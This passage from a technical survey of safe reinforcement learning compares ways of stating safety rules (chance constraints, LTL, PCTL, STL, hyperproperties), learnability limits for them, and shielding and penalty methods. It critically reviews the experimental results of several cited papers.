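Wachi and colleagues apply the same argument to expected costs, where it proves less. The limit for each step is then the expected remaining budget, which depends on the policy, and no limits fixed in advance can replace it. Suppose there are two steps, a budget of 1 and no discounting. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 at either step and none at the other meets the budget. Fixed limits that permit both such policies must allow a cost of 1 at each step, so they also permit a policy with a total cost of 2.

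Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure constraints usually give more safety and less reward than constraints on expectations. Joint chance constraints are hard to handle directly, so most algorithms for them either make strong assumptions about the environment or replace the probability with something easier to compute.

### Expected violations and the chance of a violation

The usual replacement is the expected number of unsafe steps, because

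$$\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \;\le\; \sum_{h} \Pr(s_h \text{ is unsafe}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

The inequality holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. Wachi and colleagues call the replacement a conservative approximation because a limit of 0.01 on the expected number of violations may exclude policies that violate the rule in at most 1% of episodes.

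How much the conservative approximation excludes depends on how violations cluster. Suppose policy A has one violating step in 10% of episodes, while policy B has ten violating steps in 1% of episodes. Both have 0.1 expected violating steps per episode, but their violation probabilities are 10% and 1%. A joint chance constraint of 1% permits B and excludes A. The conservative approximation excludes both because it limits expected violating steps to 0.01 per episode. B would have to reduce its expected violations tenfold to meet that limit, even though it already satisfies the chance constraint.

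Which policy is safer depends on the hazard. If a violation is a crash that destroys the robot, the clumsy policy is better. If each violating step is a second of exposure to a toxic gas, the two policies cause the same average exposure, and ten seconds in a row may do more harm than ten separate seconds. The clumsy policy does better under G(not unsafe) in both cases, because one unsafe step makes the formula false and nine more make no difference. A designer can instead write "at most three unsafe steps", which is also a safety property, but the fourth unsafe step makes that formula false and any later ones make no difference.

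### Small risks over long runs

Suppose a policy has a constant, independent risk of 0.001 of a violation at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one violation is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

If each violation has a cost of 1, an expected-cost limit of 0.001 at every step permits a policy that has an independent 0.001 chance of violating the constraint at each step. The probability of at least one violation is 99.995% after 10,000 steps and approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. A controller that acts 50 times per second takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds. To keep the chance of a violation over those 1,000 steps below 1%, the risk per step would have to be about one in 100,000.

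In LTL, "always" covers infinitely many steps, so this policy satisfies G(not unsafe) with probability 0, as does a policy with a one-in-a-billion risk per step. An agent that maximises the satisfaction probability therefore has no reason to prefer the lower-risk policy, even though it is safer in practice.

The probability of staying safe forever is positive only if the risk of a violation at each step shrinks fast enough for the sum over all steps to be finite. If the risk is 0.1% at the first step and halves at each later step, the probability of ever having a violation is at most 0.2%. In a finite MDP with a policy that depends only on the current state, the agent can stay safe forever with positive probability only if it has some chance of reaching a region where the risk is zero. Where some risk always remains, it makes more sense to limit the probability of a violation over a stated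 number of steps.

### Probabilities inside the formula

So far, the probability limit applies to the LTL formula as a whole. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) makes such limits part of the formula. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2*, distinguish between state formulas, which are true or false in a state, and path formulas, which are true or false of a trace. If φ is a path formula, then P≥q(φ) is a state formula. It is true in a state if the policy, starting there, satisfies φ with probability at least q. Because the result is again a state formula, one can put it inside another temporal operator:

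P≥0.99(G P≥0.95(G not unsafe))

This means that, with probability at least 99%, the agent visits only states from which it has at least a 95% probability of staying safe forever.

Two policies can each cause an accident in 1% of runs but distribute the risk differently. Suppose the first enters an area in 1% of its runs where an accident is certain, while the second enters an area in 2% of its runs where the chance of an accident is 50%. Neither takes any other risk. Both satisfy the simpler formula P≥0.99(G not unsafe). The nested formula permits only the first, because 2% of the second policy's runs pass through states with a risk far above 5%, whether or not an accident follows. An LTL formula could rule out the dangerous area only if someone had identified it beforehand, since half of the traces through it contain no accident.

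Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use continuing PCTL (CPCTL), a fragment of PCTL that allows "not" only in front of atomic propositions and has no "or" between state formulas. Its only temporal operator is a version of "weak until" in which the left-hand condition must still hold when the right-hand condition becomes true. The nested formula above belongs to this fragment because "always" is the special case in which the right-hand condition never becomes true. CPCTL can also express a list of separate limits on, for example, collisions, deadlocks and running out of resources, but it can't require the agent to reach a goal.

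Enforcing such a formula also takes a larger record than enforcing an LTL safety rule, which only requires tracking the state of a finite automaton. For each path formula inside the CPCTL formula, the record includes the probability with which the policy must still satisfy it from the current state, and this probability can take any value between 0 and 1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that an agent can still use this record to satisfy a CPCTL constraint during and after training.

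### Time windows and degrees of violation

In signal temporal logic (STL), the basic statements compare a function of a real-valued signal, such as a water level or a robot's position, with a number, and the operators have time windows. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use it for requirements such as a drone's periodic visits to a charging station. With time in minutes, one could write

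G[0,60] F[0,10](at charger)

At every moment of the first hour, the drone must then reach the charger within the next ten minutes.

In environments with discrete states and discrete time, STL formulas are no more expressive than LTL formulas, though they are much shorter. Yang and colleagues point out that "a holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms in LTL. Even in discrete time, STL adds a robustness value, which measures how much a trace satisfies or violates a formula. For "level ≥ 1", this value is the level minus 1. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. G takes the smallest value in its time window, and F takes the largest.

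Take the water tank's five-step trace again, with levels of 3, 2.5, 2, 4 and 6 litres at seconds 0 to 4.

| Formula | Calculation | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| G[0,4](level ≥ 1) | smallest of 2, 1.5, 1, 3 and 5 | 1 |
| F[0,3](level ≥ 6) | largest of −3, −3.5, −4 and −2 | −2 |
| both, joined by "and" | smaller of 1 and −2 | −2 |

A positive value means that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that the trace violates it. If the value is exactly 0, the formula itself has to be checked. The tank satisfies the first formula with 1 litre to spare, so the verdict would stay the same even if every reading were off by slightly less than a litre. It violates the second formula by 2 litres, because the level at second 3 is 4 litres. The readings would miss a dip that happened between them.

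A learning algorithm can use such a number, unlike a truth value, to tell a near miss from a disaster. But G takes the minimum, so a tank that sits at 0.9 litres for a second gets the same value, −0.1, as one that sits there for an hour. (A cost of 1 per unsafe second measures how long the level was too low but not how low it was.) If one rule is about litres and another about degrees, the choice of units can determine which rule sets the minimum. The value also belongs to a single trace, so an average over runs can hide violations. A policy that scores +1 in 90% of runs and −1 in the rest averages 0.8, even though it breaks the rule in 10% of runs.

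### Rules that compare several traces

Suppose a hospital delivery robot must not reveal whether a certain patient is in, and anyone can watch it turn left or right at the end of a corridor. A robot that always turns left reveals nothing about the patient, and neither does one that always turns right. A robot that turns left when the patient is in and right when the patient is out shows anyone watching whether the patient is in.

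The third robot has only two possible traces. The first robot can also produce "patient in, turn left", and the second can also produce "patient out, turn right". Any rule that is checked on each trace separately and permits the two robots that do not leak therefore also permits the third, whose leak can be detected only by comparing traces.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider call requirements of this kind hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces are in that set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so it can refer to the system's behaviour as a whole. A limit on the average response time over all runs is another example, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. LTL and STL formulas constrain single traces, so they cannot express these requirements, however large the automaton.

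### LTL among seventeen formalisms

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways to state an agent's objective. These include LTL, ordinary discounted rewards, the average reward per step over an infinite run, and reward machines, which are automata that select a reward function based on what has happened so far. Each formalism ranks policies from better to worse. The paper counts one formalism as at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking that the other can, in every finite environment.

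A comparison of 17 formalisms for specifying objectives determined, for every pair, whether each can express everything the other can. LTL can't express everything that any of the other 16 can, but some of them can express everything LTL can. One of these gives each trace an arbitrary score and averages the scores. Five of the formalisms, including LTL, reward machines and average rewards, can each express a ranking of policies that none of the other four can.

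LTL can sharply distinguish between nearly identical policies. For example, a policy that leaves the start state with probability ε at each step satisfies the formula "stay in the start state forever" with probability 1 if ε = 0 and probability 0 if ε > 0. Discounted rewards, including those of reward machines, can't reproduce this jump because a tiny change to a policy changes its expected return only slightly. Average rewards allow jumps, but they ignore anything that happens only in the early part of a run, whereas an LTL formula can depend on the first step.

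An LTL formula can't express degrees. If the environment and the policies are deterministic, each policy produces one trace, and the formula is either true or false of it. With only two possible values, the formula can't strictly rank three policies that hit zero, one and ten bombs from best to worst. A reward of −1 per bomb can, provided the discounting isn't too steep.

They also show that no objective that gives each trace a score and maximises the average can express the requirement that an outcome have a probability of at least 50%, with anything above that equally good. A higher score for that outcome also rewards raising its probability from 60% to 70%. Maximising the probability of satisfying an LTL formula is an objective of this type, with scores of 0 and 1. This seems like a good reason to treat "safe with probability at least 99%" as a separate constraint instead of including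 it in the objective.

The comparison covers only policies that choose actions from the current state alone, although many of the results carry over to policies with memory. It also requires complete rankings of policies, while a constraint only has to separate permitted policies from forbidden ones. Subramani and colleagues didn't study how hard each formalism is to optimise, and they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general.

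### Two environments that look the same

Even if a formula expresses a rule exactly, the agent may still have to learn from experience how to satisfy it. Yang and colleagues ask when this learning can come with a guarantee, using the standard notion of a probably approximately correct (PAC) algorithm. The user picks an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. It must do this in every environment, using a number of samples that grows at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

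Their counterexample consists of two environments with the same three states. The agent starts in g and has two actions. The states h and q are final.

| Action in g | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | to h with probability p, otherwise stay in g | to q with probability p, otherwise stay in g |
| a2 | to q with probability p, otherwise stay in g | to h with probability p, otherwise stay in g |

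Suppose the rule is F h, "eventually reach h". An agent that always chooses a1 satisfies it with probability 1 in the first environment and probability 0 in the second. Now suppose the rule is G(not q), "never reach q". The agent can't stay in g forever, because both actions eventually lead out of it with probability 1. To avoid q it has to end up in h, so the best policy is the same as for F h, and the safety rule is just as hard to learn as the liveness rule.

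The agent can tell the environments apart only by observing a transition out of g. The probability of seeing one within N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, the agent has at most about a 0.1% chance of seeing one in 1,000 steps. If it doesn't see one, it has only seen both actions leave it in g, and it has to guess which environment it is in.

For any policy, the satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can be close to optimal in both. From this, Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of samples:

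$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is about 2.3 million samples if p is one in a million, and 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. The agent doesn't know p, so no number of samples is enough for all environments. This is true even if the agent can try any action in any state as often as it likes, as in a simulator.

The theorem generalises this to all of LTL. A formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps always settles whether it holds. For every other formula, the agent can repeat some stretch of behaviour any number of times without settling the formula. For the rule against staying on a bomb for three consecutive steps, this stretch is a step without a bomb. One can then label the states so that the agent repeats this stretch in g, and one exit leads to satisfying the formula and the other to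 violating it. "Never enter a forbidden state", "don't enter before getting permission" and "answer every request within three steps" are not PAC-learnable, because no fixed number of steps settles them on every trace. Permission settles the second rule, for example, but it may take any number of steps to arrive.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms, in one case on the formula F h in these same environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. With enough samples, the algorithms almost always found a near-optimal policy, but the number they needed rose steeply as p fell. This was expected from the proof, but it shows that the problem affects algorithms people use and isn't confined to extremely small probabilities.

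### Ways around the theorem

A wrong choice in g also takes a long time to do harm. With p at one in a million, an agent that picks the wrong action has only about a 0.1% chance of reaching q within 1,000 steps. If the rule covers only those 1,000 steps, a risk too rare to show up in training is also too rare to matter much. Yang and colleagues prove that every finitary formula is PAC-learnable by translating it into rewards over a fixed number of steps. The STL formulas of Yüksel and colleagues have finite time windows, which give them a fixed horizon. However, a rule about 1,000 steps does not constrain step 1,001, so the agent may end the period heading for a cliff it can no longer avoid.

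Discounting limits the horizon gradually. In geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, each temporal operator has a random time limit. Suppose "always" has a 1% chance of expiring after each step. A policy with a risk of 0.001 per step then violates the rule with a probability of about 9%, compared with about 1% for a risk of 0.0001. Under ordinary LTL, both policies would violate the rule with probability 1. However, *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) points out that discounted versions of LTL differ significantly in meaning from the original. Other methods relax LTL with a parameter and recover the original formula as the parameter approaches a limit. For some of them, a fixed value already gives the optimal policy for the original formula, but which value does so depends on the unknown transition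 probabilities.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a more general condition under which learning can come with a guarantee. Roughly, an objective is computably continuous if a program can approximate a trace's value to any desired accuracy from a long enough initial part. Discounted reward meets this condition. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the steps after the first 200 add less than 0.001 to the return. G(not unsafe) doesn't meet the condition, because its value can drop from 1 to 0 after any number of safe steps.

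A designer can also keep the original formula and assume more about the environment. If the designer knows that no possible transition has a probability below 0.01, the lower bound for the pair of environments drops to about 230 samples. The algorithm of Perez and colleagues instead requires the recurrence time, which is how long a run must be before it has, with high probability, entered a set of states it will never leave and visited each of them twice. From then on, the run's finite record shows which states it will keep visiting forever. Given the recurrence time, the algorithm learns a near-optimal policy for any LTL formula, and the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with the recurrence time and the other parameters.

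The recurrence time itself can be enormous. If the smallest positive transition probability is p_min and there are |S| states, Perez and colleagues prove that the recurrence time T for an error of ε satisfies

$$T \le 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\!\left(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\right)}$$

For ten states, a smallest probability p_min of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 600 billion steps. This is a worst case, and the true value may be far smaller, but a designer who knows only p_min has to use the bound.

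The guarantee also applies only to the final policy and doesn't cover training. The algorithm assumes that an action it hasn't tried often enough leads to success, so the agent tries it. This is a sensible way to explore unless the action is dangerous, such as driving off a bridge.

Other approaches weaken the guarantee. Some algorithms return the best guarantee they can establish in the available time, which may be no guarantee at all, as Yang and colleagues note. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that an agent can learn LTL objectives in the limit by translating them into average rewards. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because learning in the limit guarantees nothing after any particular number of samples.

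The translation works only if the reward can depend on earlier steps. If one policy goes straight to a safe loop and another passes through an unsafe state before entering the same loop, any reward function that depends only on the current step gives both policies the same long-run average, although only the first satisfies G(not unsafe). A reward machine can record the violation and give zero reward from then on. The 2024 result shows that such finite memory is enough for every LTL formula.

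Whether an agent can stay safe with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, so a designer with a strict safety rule may not need the transition probabilities. In an example that Perez and colleagues adapt from earlier work, the agent should stay in its starting state forever. One action always keeps it there, and the other leaves with a small probability p. An agent without prior knowledge has to see the second action leave the state before it can tell the two apart, which may take millions of attempts. Someone who knows that only the second action can leave will choose the first one immediately, whatever p is. Knowing which transitions are possible would also settle the choice between a1 and a2 in the two environments above. But the designer has to know all of them, since one overlooked transition can make the "safe" action unsafe.

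## Simulation experiments with agents trained under written constraints

A designer who knows which transitions are possible can often use a shield to keep an agent from breaking a safety rule, even while it is still learning. The shield blocks or replaces actions that could lead to an unavoidable violation. A softer approach allows violations but penalizes the agent for them. In simulations, agents with shields commit few or no violations, but the designer has to supply a lot of knowledge about the environment. Penalties require less knowledge but give much weaker assurance.

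### A shield for a water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues explain shielding with a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. The energy its heater uses depends on the water level in a way the designer doesn't know, so the agent has to learn how to save energy. It controls only the inlet valve and must obey this formula:

G(level > 0)
and G(level < 100)
and G((open and X closed) → (XX closed and XXX closed))
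and G((closed and X open) → (XX open and XXX open))

The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

The designer also needs a coarse model of the tank. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and nothing flows in while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out in either case. The model gives no probabilities for these ranges and leaves out the heater, which is irrelevant to the rule. The model must include everything the real tank can do, but it may also include things the tank never does.

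A program then combines the model with the formula's automaton into a two-player game. At each step, the environment picks any observation of the water level, and the controller picks a valve position. The controller loses if it breaks the rule while the tank behaves as the model allows. If the tank does something the model excludes, the controller wins automatically, because it isn't required to handle that behavior. The game has 602 states once all the lost states are merged into one and all the automatically won states into another.

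The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can always avoid losing, whatever the environment does. To find it, the program removes the lost state, then repeatedly removes every state from which the environment can force the game into a removed state, until there are no more to remove. The shield permits an action only if every state it could lead to is in the winning region.

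If the valve is closed and the level is 94 litres, opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, 2 litres per second flow in and nothing flows out, which brings the level to 100 and breaks the rule. From 93 litres, the worst case is 99. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, a threshold that does not appear in the formula. After the valve is closed, the tank may lose 1 litre per second for up to three seconds. This is safe from 4 litres but not from 3, so after the shield opens the valve at a low level, it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, a threshold that is also absent from the formula.

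Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible given the model. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, a violation would have positive probability whatever the agent did next. But a loose model still makes the shield stricter than the real tank requires. If the true inflow never exceeded 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 96 litres would be safe, but the shield would still block it. An overly narrow model is worse, because the guarantee no longer holds if the inflow reaches 3 litres per second.

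### Filtering the options or correcting the choice

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works for an agent that has already been trained, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

When the shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from it. The designer can penalize the agent for the action it proposed, which teaches it to avoid that action without ever carrying it out, or credit the proposed action with the replacement's reward. With the second option, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, which is harmless as long as the shield corrects them. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training, since even a penalty doesn't guarantee that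 the final policy proposes only safe actions.

The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions. The shield carries out the first safe one, and the agent can learn about several actions in one step.

### Four early experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a driving task, an Atari game and the water tank. In the 9x9 grid with the bomb rule, building the shield took 2 seconds. Only agents without a shield received negative rewards. Increasing the penalty for unsafe actions didn't solve the problem, since the agent trained this way never reached the highest reward. In a 15x9 grid with a moving opponent, the only shielded agent to find the best path was the one that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrected ones.

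In the driving task, a car circles a block in a 480-by-480-pixel area. At each step, it moves 3 pixels and turns by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input is which side of the car has a wall within 60 pixels. That is enough because the car's tightest turn has a radius of about 23 pixels. An agent without a shield still crashed at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster.

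In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The rules required it to surface in time and not to surface without a diver while it had enough oxygen. The shield prevented all violations and left the score about the same. In the tank experiment, two standard learning algorithms found the best policy with and without a shield, but much sooner with one.

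The absence of violations was expected, since the proof rules them out whenever the model is correct. The more informative finding is that the shields didn't reduce performance and often sped up learning, presumably because the agents spent less time on bad actions. This evidence consists mostly of learning curves from small environments.

### Estimating the model from samples

Alshiekh and colleagues regard the need for an approximate model as the main drawback of their method, and as unavoidable. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how to build the model from samples:

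1. Try every action in every state of a simulator many times, and count where each one leads.
2. For every transition, compute a range that contains the true probability with high confidence.
3. Combine this model with the rule's automaton. For each state, compute the lowest violation probability that the agent can guarantee if all transition probabilities take their worst values within these ranges.
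4. Give the agent a violation budget, such as 1%, which it divides among the possible next states whenever it acts. Each state must receive at least the amount from step 3, and the expected budget in the worst case must not exceed the current one.

Suppose the agent has a risk budget of 4%. In 20 trials, an action led to a slippery cell twice and to a harmless cell 18 times. From the slippery cell, even the best policy has a 20% risk of a violation. If the agent treats the observed frequency of 10% as exact, the action's risk is 2%, which is within the budget. But the 95% confidence interval for reaching the slippery cell runs from about 1% to 32%, so the risk could be as high as 6.3%. The robust shield therefore limits how often the agent may choose the action, to at most 63% of the time if the alternative is free of risk. If the action leads to the slippery cell in 200 of 2,000 trials,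 the upper limit falls to about 11% and the worst-case risk to 2.3%, so the shield permits the action without restriction. In practice each interval has to be wider, because all of them must hold at once.

The shield guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that every policy it permits satisfies the formula with the required probability during and after training. However, samples alone can't rule out an unseen transition, which is the same obstacle as in the learnability theorem. The designer must therefore know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for each.

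Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared robust shields with a shield that has the true probabilities and one that uses observed frequencies. The tasks were two versions each of media streaming, a grid with coloured regions and bombs, and Pacman. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair, set the overall confidence to 95%, and averaged the results over three training runs.

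The robust shields met the required safety probability. Agents using the shield based on observed frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety threshold when the shield was built from few or moderately many samples. With too few samples, the robust method sometimes couldn't produce a shield, for example in a slippery version of Pacman. With more samples, agents using the robust shields earned rewards approaching those of agents whose shield was built from the true model.

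Each evaluation used only 15 episodes. A policy with a 5% violation risk completes 15 episodes without a violation 46% of the time, so the proof supports the guarantee better than the measurements do. Collecting the samples also means trying every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, which is fine in a simulator but defeats the purpose of the safety constraints when training a real robot.

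### Shields for nested probabilities

SC2, the algorithm by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues for CPCTL, extends shields to rules that contain probabilities. It takes the complete MDP as input, so it doesn't reduce the knowledge that shields need.

The algorithm first computes which combinations of satisfaction probabilities the agent can achieve from each state. The agent's state then includes the record of promised probabilities that CPCTL rules require. When the agent acts, it chooses probabilities for the available actions and new promises for each possible next state. The shield checks that the new promises are achievable and, on average, sufficient to keep the current ones.

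A neural network can't easily produce choices that satisfy all these conditions. SC2 therefore mixes the network's output with a known safe choice, using just enough of the safe choice to make the result permissible. The proof also covers the random exploration the agent needs during training.

The experiments use the rule P≥q(G P≥0.6(G not unsafe)), with q set to 0.5 or 0.9. Under this rule, the agent must, with probability at least q, avoid every state where its chance of staying safe is below 60%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues interpret these as states where a human might take over. They include the unsafe states, so at most 10% of runs can violate safety when q = 0.9. When q = 0.5, the limit is 40%, because the starting state must also have at least a 60% chance of staying safe. Both limits are much looser than the 1% to 5% used in other shielding experiments.

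One of the four environments is a media-streaming buffer with room for 20 packets. At each step, a packet leaves with probability 0.7, and the agent chooses between a fast mode, in which a new packet arrives with probability 0.9, and a slow mode, in which one arrives with probability 0.1. The agent loses a point whenever the buffer is empty, and the state becomes unsafe once the agent has used the fast mode for more than half of the episode. The other environments are a 15x15 grid with bombs and two sizes of Pacman, the larger of which has over 100,000 states.

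Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report reward curves averaged over three training runs, or five for the larger Pacman. They compare the two values of q but no other algorithms, and they rely on the proof for safety and do not measure it. The experiments show that an agent can learn under such a shield in a fairly large environment, but not how much reward a simpler rule or method would have earned.

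### A second policy that returns to safety

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies at once. The task policy is trained to maximise reward, and the backup policy is trained only to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule. Whenever the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates how likely a violation would be if the agent took that action and then followed the backup policy. If the risk is below the limit for that step, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

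The guarantee holds only if the limits for all steps add up to no more than the permitted violation probability. If 5% is permitted over an episode of 100 steps, each step could have a limit of 0.05%. For infinitely long runs, the limits have to shrink over time. Goodall and Belardinelli consider equal limits too conservative in practice, so they keep a running budget and subtract only the risk of an immediate violation at each step.

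RECREG has three modes. In the exact mode, the designer knows the transition probabilities, and the guarantee holds from the first step. In the model-based mode, the agent estimates these probabilities from its own experience. In the model-free mode, it estimates the violation risk directly. All three modes assume that any danger above the allowed limit shows up within a fixed number of steps, H. For a submerged submarine, the oxygen supply limits this number of steps.

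The two modes without a known model can't protect an agent that has just begun to learn. For the model-based guarantee, the number of visits to every combination of state and action must be of the order

$$\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

where ε' is the tolerated error, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the probability that the estimates fail. With H = 10 and ε' = 0.001, the first factor alone is 100 million. The agent must also try the dangerous actions this often. For the model-free mode, Goodall and Belardinelli prove safety only once the estimates have converged.

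The experiments compared RECREG with seven other methods in small environments, with ten training runs each. RECREG met the required safety probability in almost all cases, with exceptions mainly in larger environments. The other methods met it less consistently, and those that did often earned less reward. The results are averages over the last 100 episodes of training, so they don't include violations at the start, when the estimates are worst.

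Goodall and Belardinelli also compare the exact mode with ProbShield. Both have access to the transition probabilities, and ProbShield divides a violation budget among possible next states, much as the robust shield does.

| Environment | Required safety | RECREG return | RECREG safety | ProbShield return | ProbShield safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
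| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.978 |
| Colour bombs | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Mini-Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

Each method falls slightly short of the requirement in one environment, by no more than the reported margin of error. In media streaming, RECREG earns more reward at least partly because it uses more of the permitted risk. In the other three environments, it is safer and earns more reward. ProbShield should in theory do at least as well, because its shield doesn't exclude the best safe policy. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute its lower returns to the way the agent must divide the permitted risk among all possible next states at every step, which gives it many more choices to learn.

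For larger environments, RECREG was combined with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains a policy inside it. In Seaquest, one rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG earned more reward than two other constrained versions of DreamerV3, one of which adjusts a cost weight, and had a low violation rate. With DreamerV3, the safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of a neural network's predictions.

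### Deadlines and moving targets

Some rules require the agent to be in a certain place by a certain time. Yüksel and colleagues enforce STL rules of this kind for a simulated robot whose charging stations move in ways it can't predict. They use a control barrier function, which is positive as long as the agent can still meet its deadline. For a single target, it is

$$b = \tau - \frac{d + v\tau}{u - w}$$

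where τ is the remaining time, d the distance to the target, v the target's top speed, u the agent's top speed, and w the strongest possible disturbance, such as wind. The fraction is the time the agent needs if the target moves straight away from it and the wind always blows against it.

Suppose the charger is 20 metres away and the deadline is in 60 seconds. The agent can move at 1 metre per second, while the charger and the wind can each reach 0.2 metres per second. In the worst case, the agent must cover 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 metres, and the wind slows it to 0.8 metres per second. The trip then takes 40 seconds, which leaves 20 to spare. If the charger stays 20 metres away, the agent can do other things until about 33 seconds remain. At every step, an optimiser searches for the smallest change to the agent's chosen movement that keeps b from falling too fast. When a rule includes several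 targets, the method also chooses an order in which the agent can reach them all in time.

In one experiment, the agent earned reward by monitoring a fixed area but had to visit one of two moving chargers within every window of 90 time steps. It satisfied this rule in 99.56% of cases during training. In a harder task, the agent had to reach and stay with two randomly moving targets in separate time windows and also recharge regularly, and the satisfaction rate was 95.2%. Both agents earned less than an agent without constraints, the only other method compared, because every trip took them away from the rewarding area.

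Yüksel and colleagues say that most violations were late arrivals. The optimiser may relax the barrier condition when the agent can't move fast enough, and their theorem bounds the resulting delay in terms of the amount of relaxation. But this amount isn't fixed beforehand, so a designer can't calculate the longest possible delay. The method doesn't need a full model of the environment, but it assumes that the agent can move in any direction at once and that the designer knows the top speeds of the agent and all targets.

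### Charging the agent for violations

PPO is a popular learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add LTL rules to it without blocking any actions. An automaton monitors each rule and emits a cost when the agent violates it, with larger costs for more important rules. The algorithm, PPO-LTL, then treats these costs as a cumulative cost constraint. After each update, it adjusts the weight λ of the costs:

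$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(\hat{J} - d)\big)$$

Here Ĵ is the measured cost, d is the limit, and α is the step size. If the measured cost is 0.15, the limit is 0.05, and α = 0.01, λ rises by 0.001. Once the cost is below the limit, λ falls and the reward gets more weight relative to the cost.

The method needs no model of the environment, only detectors for the propositions in the formulas. It also adds little computation. In one environment, training took 235 seconds, compared with 226 for plain PPO. Zhang and colleagues prove that training approaches a region around a point where small changes no longer help. There may still be violations at that point, and the proof doesn't limit violations during training.

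The algorithm was tested in ZonesEnv, where a robot moves between coloured zones, and in the driving simulator CARLA. Each result is an average over three training runs. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts its cost weight in the same way as the algorithm but has no temporal rules.

| Method | ZonesEnv reward | ZonesEnv wall hits | CARLA collision rate | CARLA route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 17.95 ± 0.84 | 3.7 ± 2.1% | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 |
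| PPO with a shield | 15.92 ± 0.55 | 12.0 ± 2.0% | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 0.072 ± 0.036 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.23 ± 1.51 | 6.0 ± 2.0% | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 0.077 ± 0.051 |
| PPO-LTL, strict limit | 17.86 ± 0.73 | 4.3 ± 3.5% | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 |
| PPO-LTL, relaxed limit | 18.61 ± 0.67 | 4.7 ± 3.1% | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that PPO-LTL consistently reduces violations, but these numbers don't support that. In ZonesEnv, plain PPO hits the wall least often. The final λ for PPO-LTL was below 0.005, so the costs may have had little influence on the policy by the end of training. Hitting a wall is also different from breaking a temporal rule. They report a large violation cost for PPO-Lagrangian but no comparable figure for PPO-LTL, so it's unclear how well PPO-LTL followed its rules.

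The CARLA results look better, with a 45% lower collision rate under the strict limit, but the ranges overlap widely. The same table also lists 154 collisions for strict PPO-LTL and 8 for plain PPO, which is hard to reconcile with the lower rate. The relaxed version completes the most of its route, but still less than a quarter.

It's also doubtful that the temporal part of the rules caused the difference. One variant with only a collision cost had a collision rate of 0.193 and completed 27% of the route, though with a very large spread. When Zhang and colleagues removed the collision rule from PPO-LTL, the collision rate was 0.159, between those of the two full versions.

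### Rewarding progress on the rule

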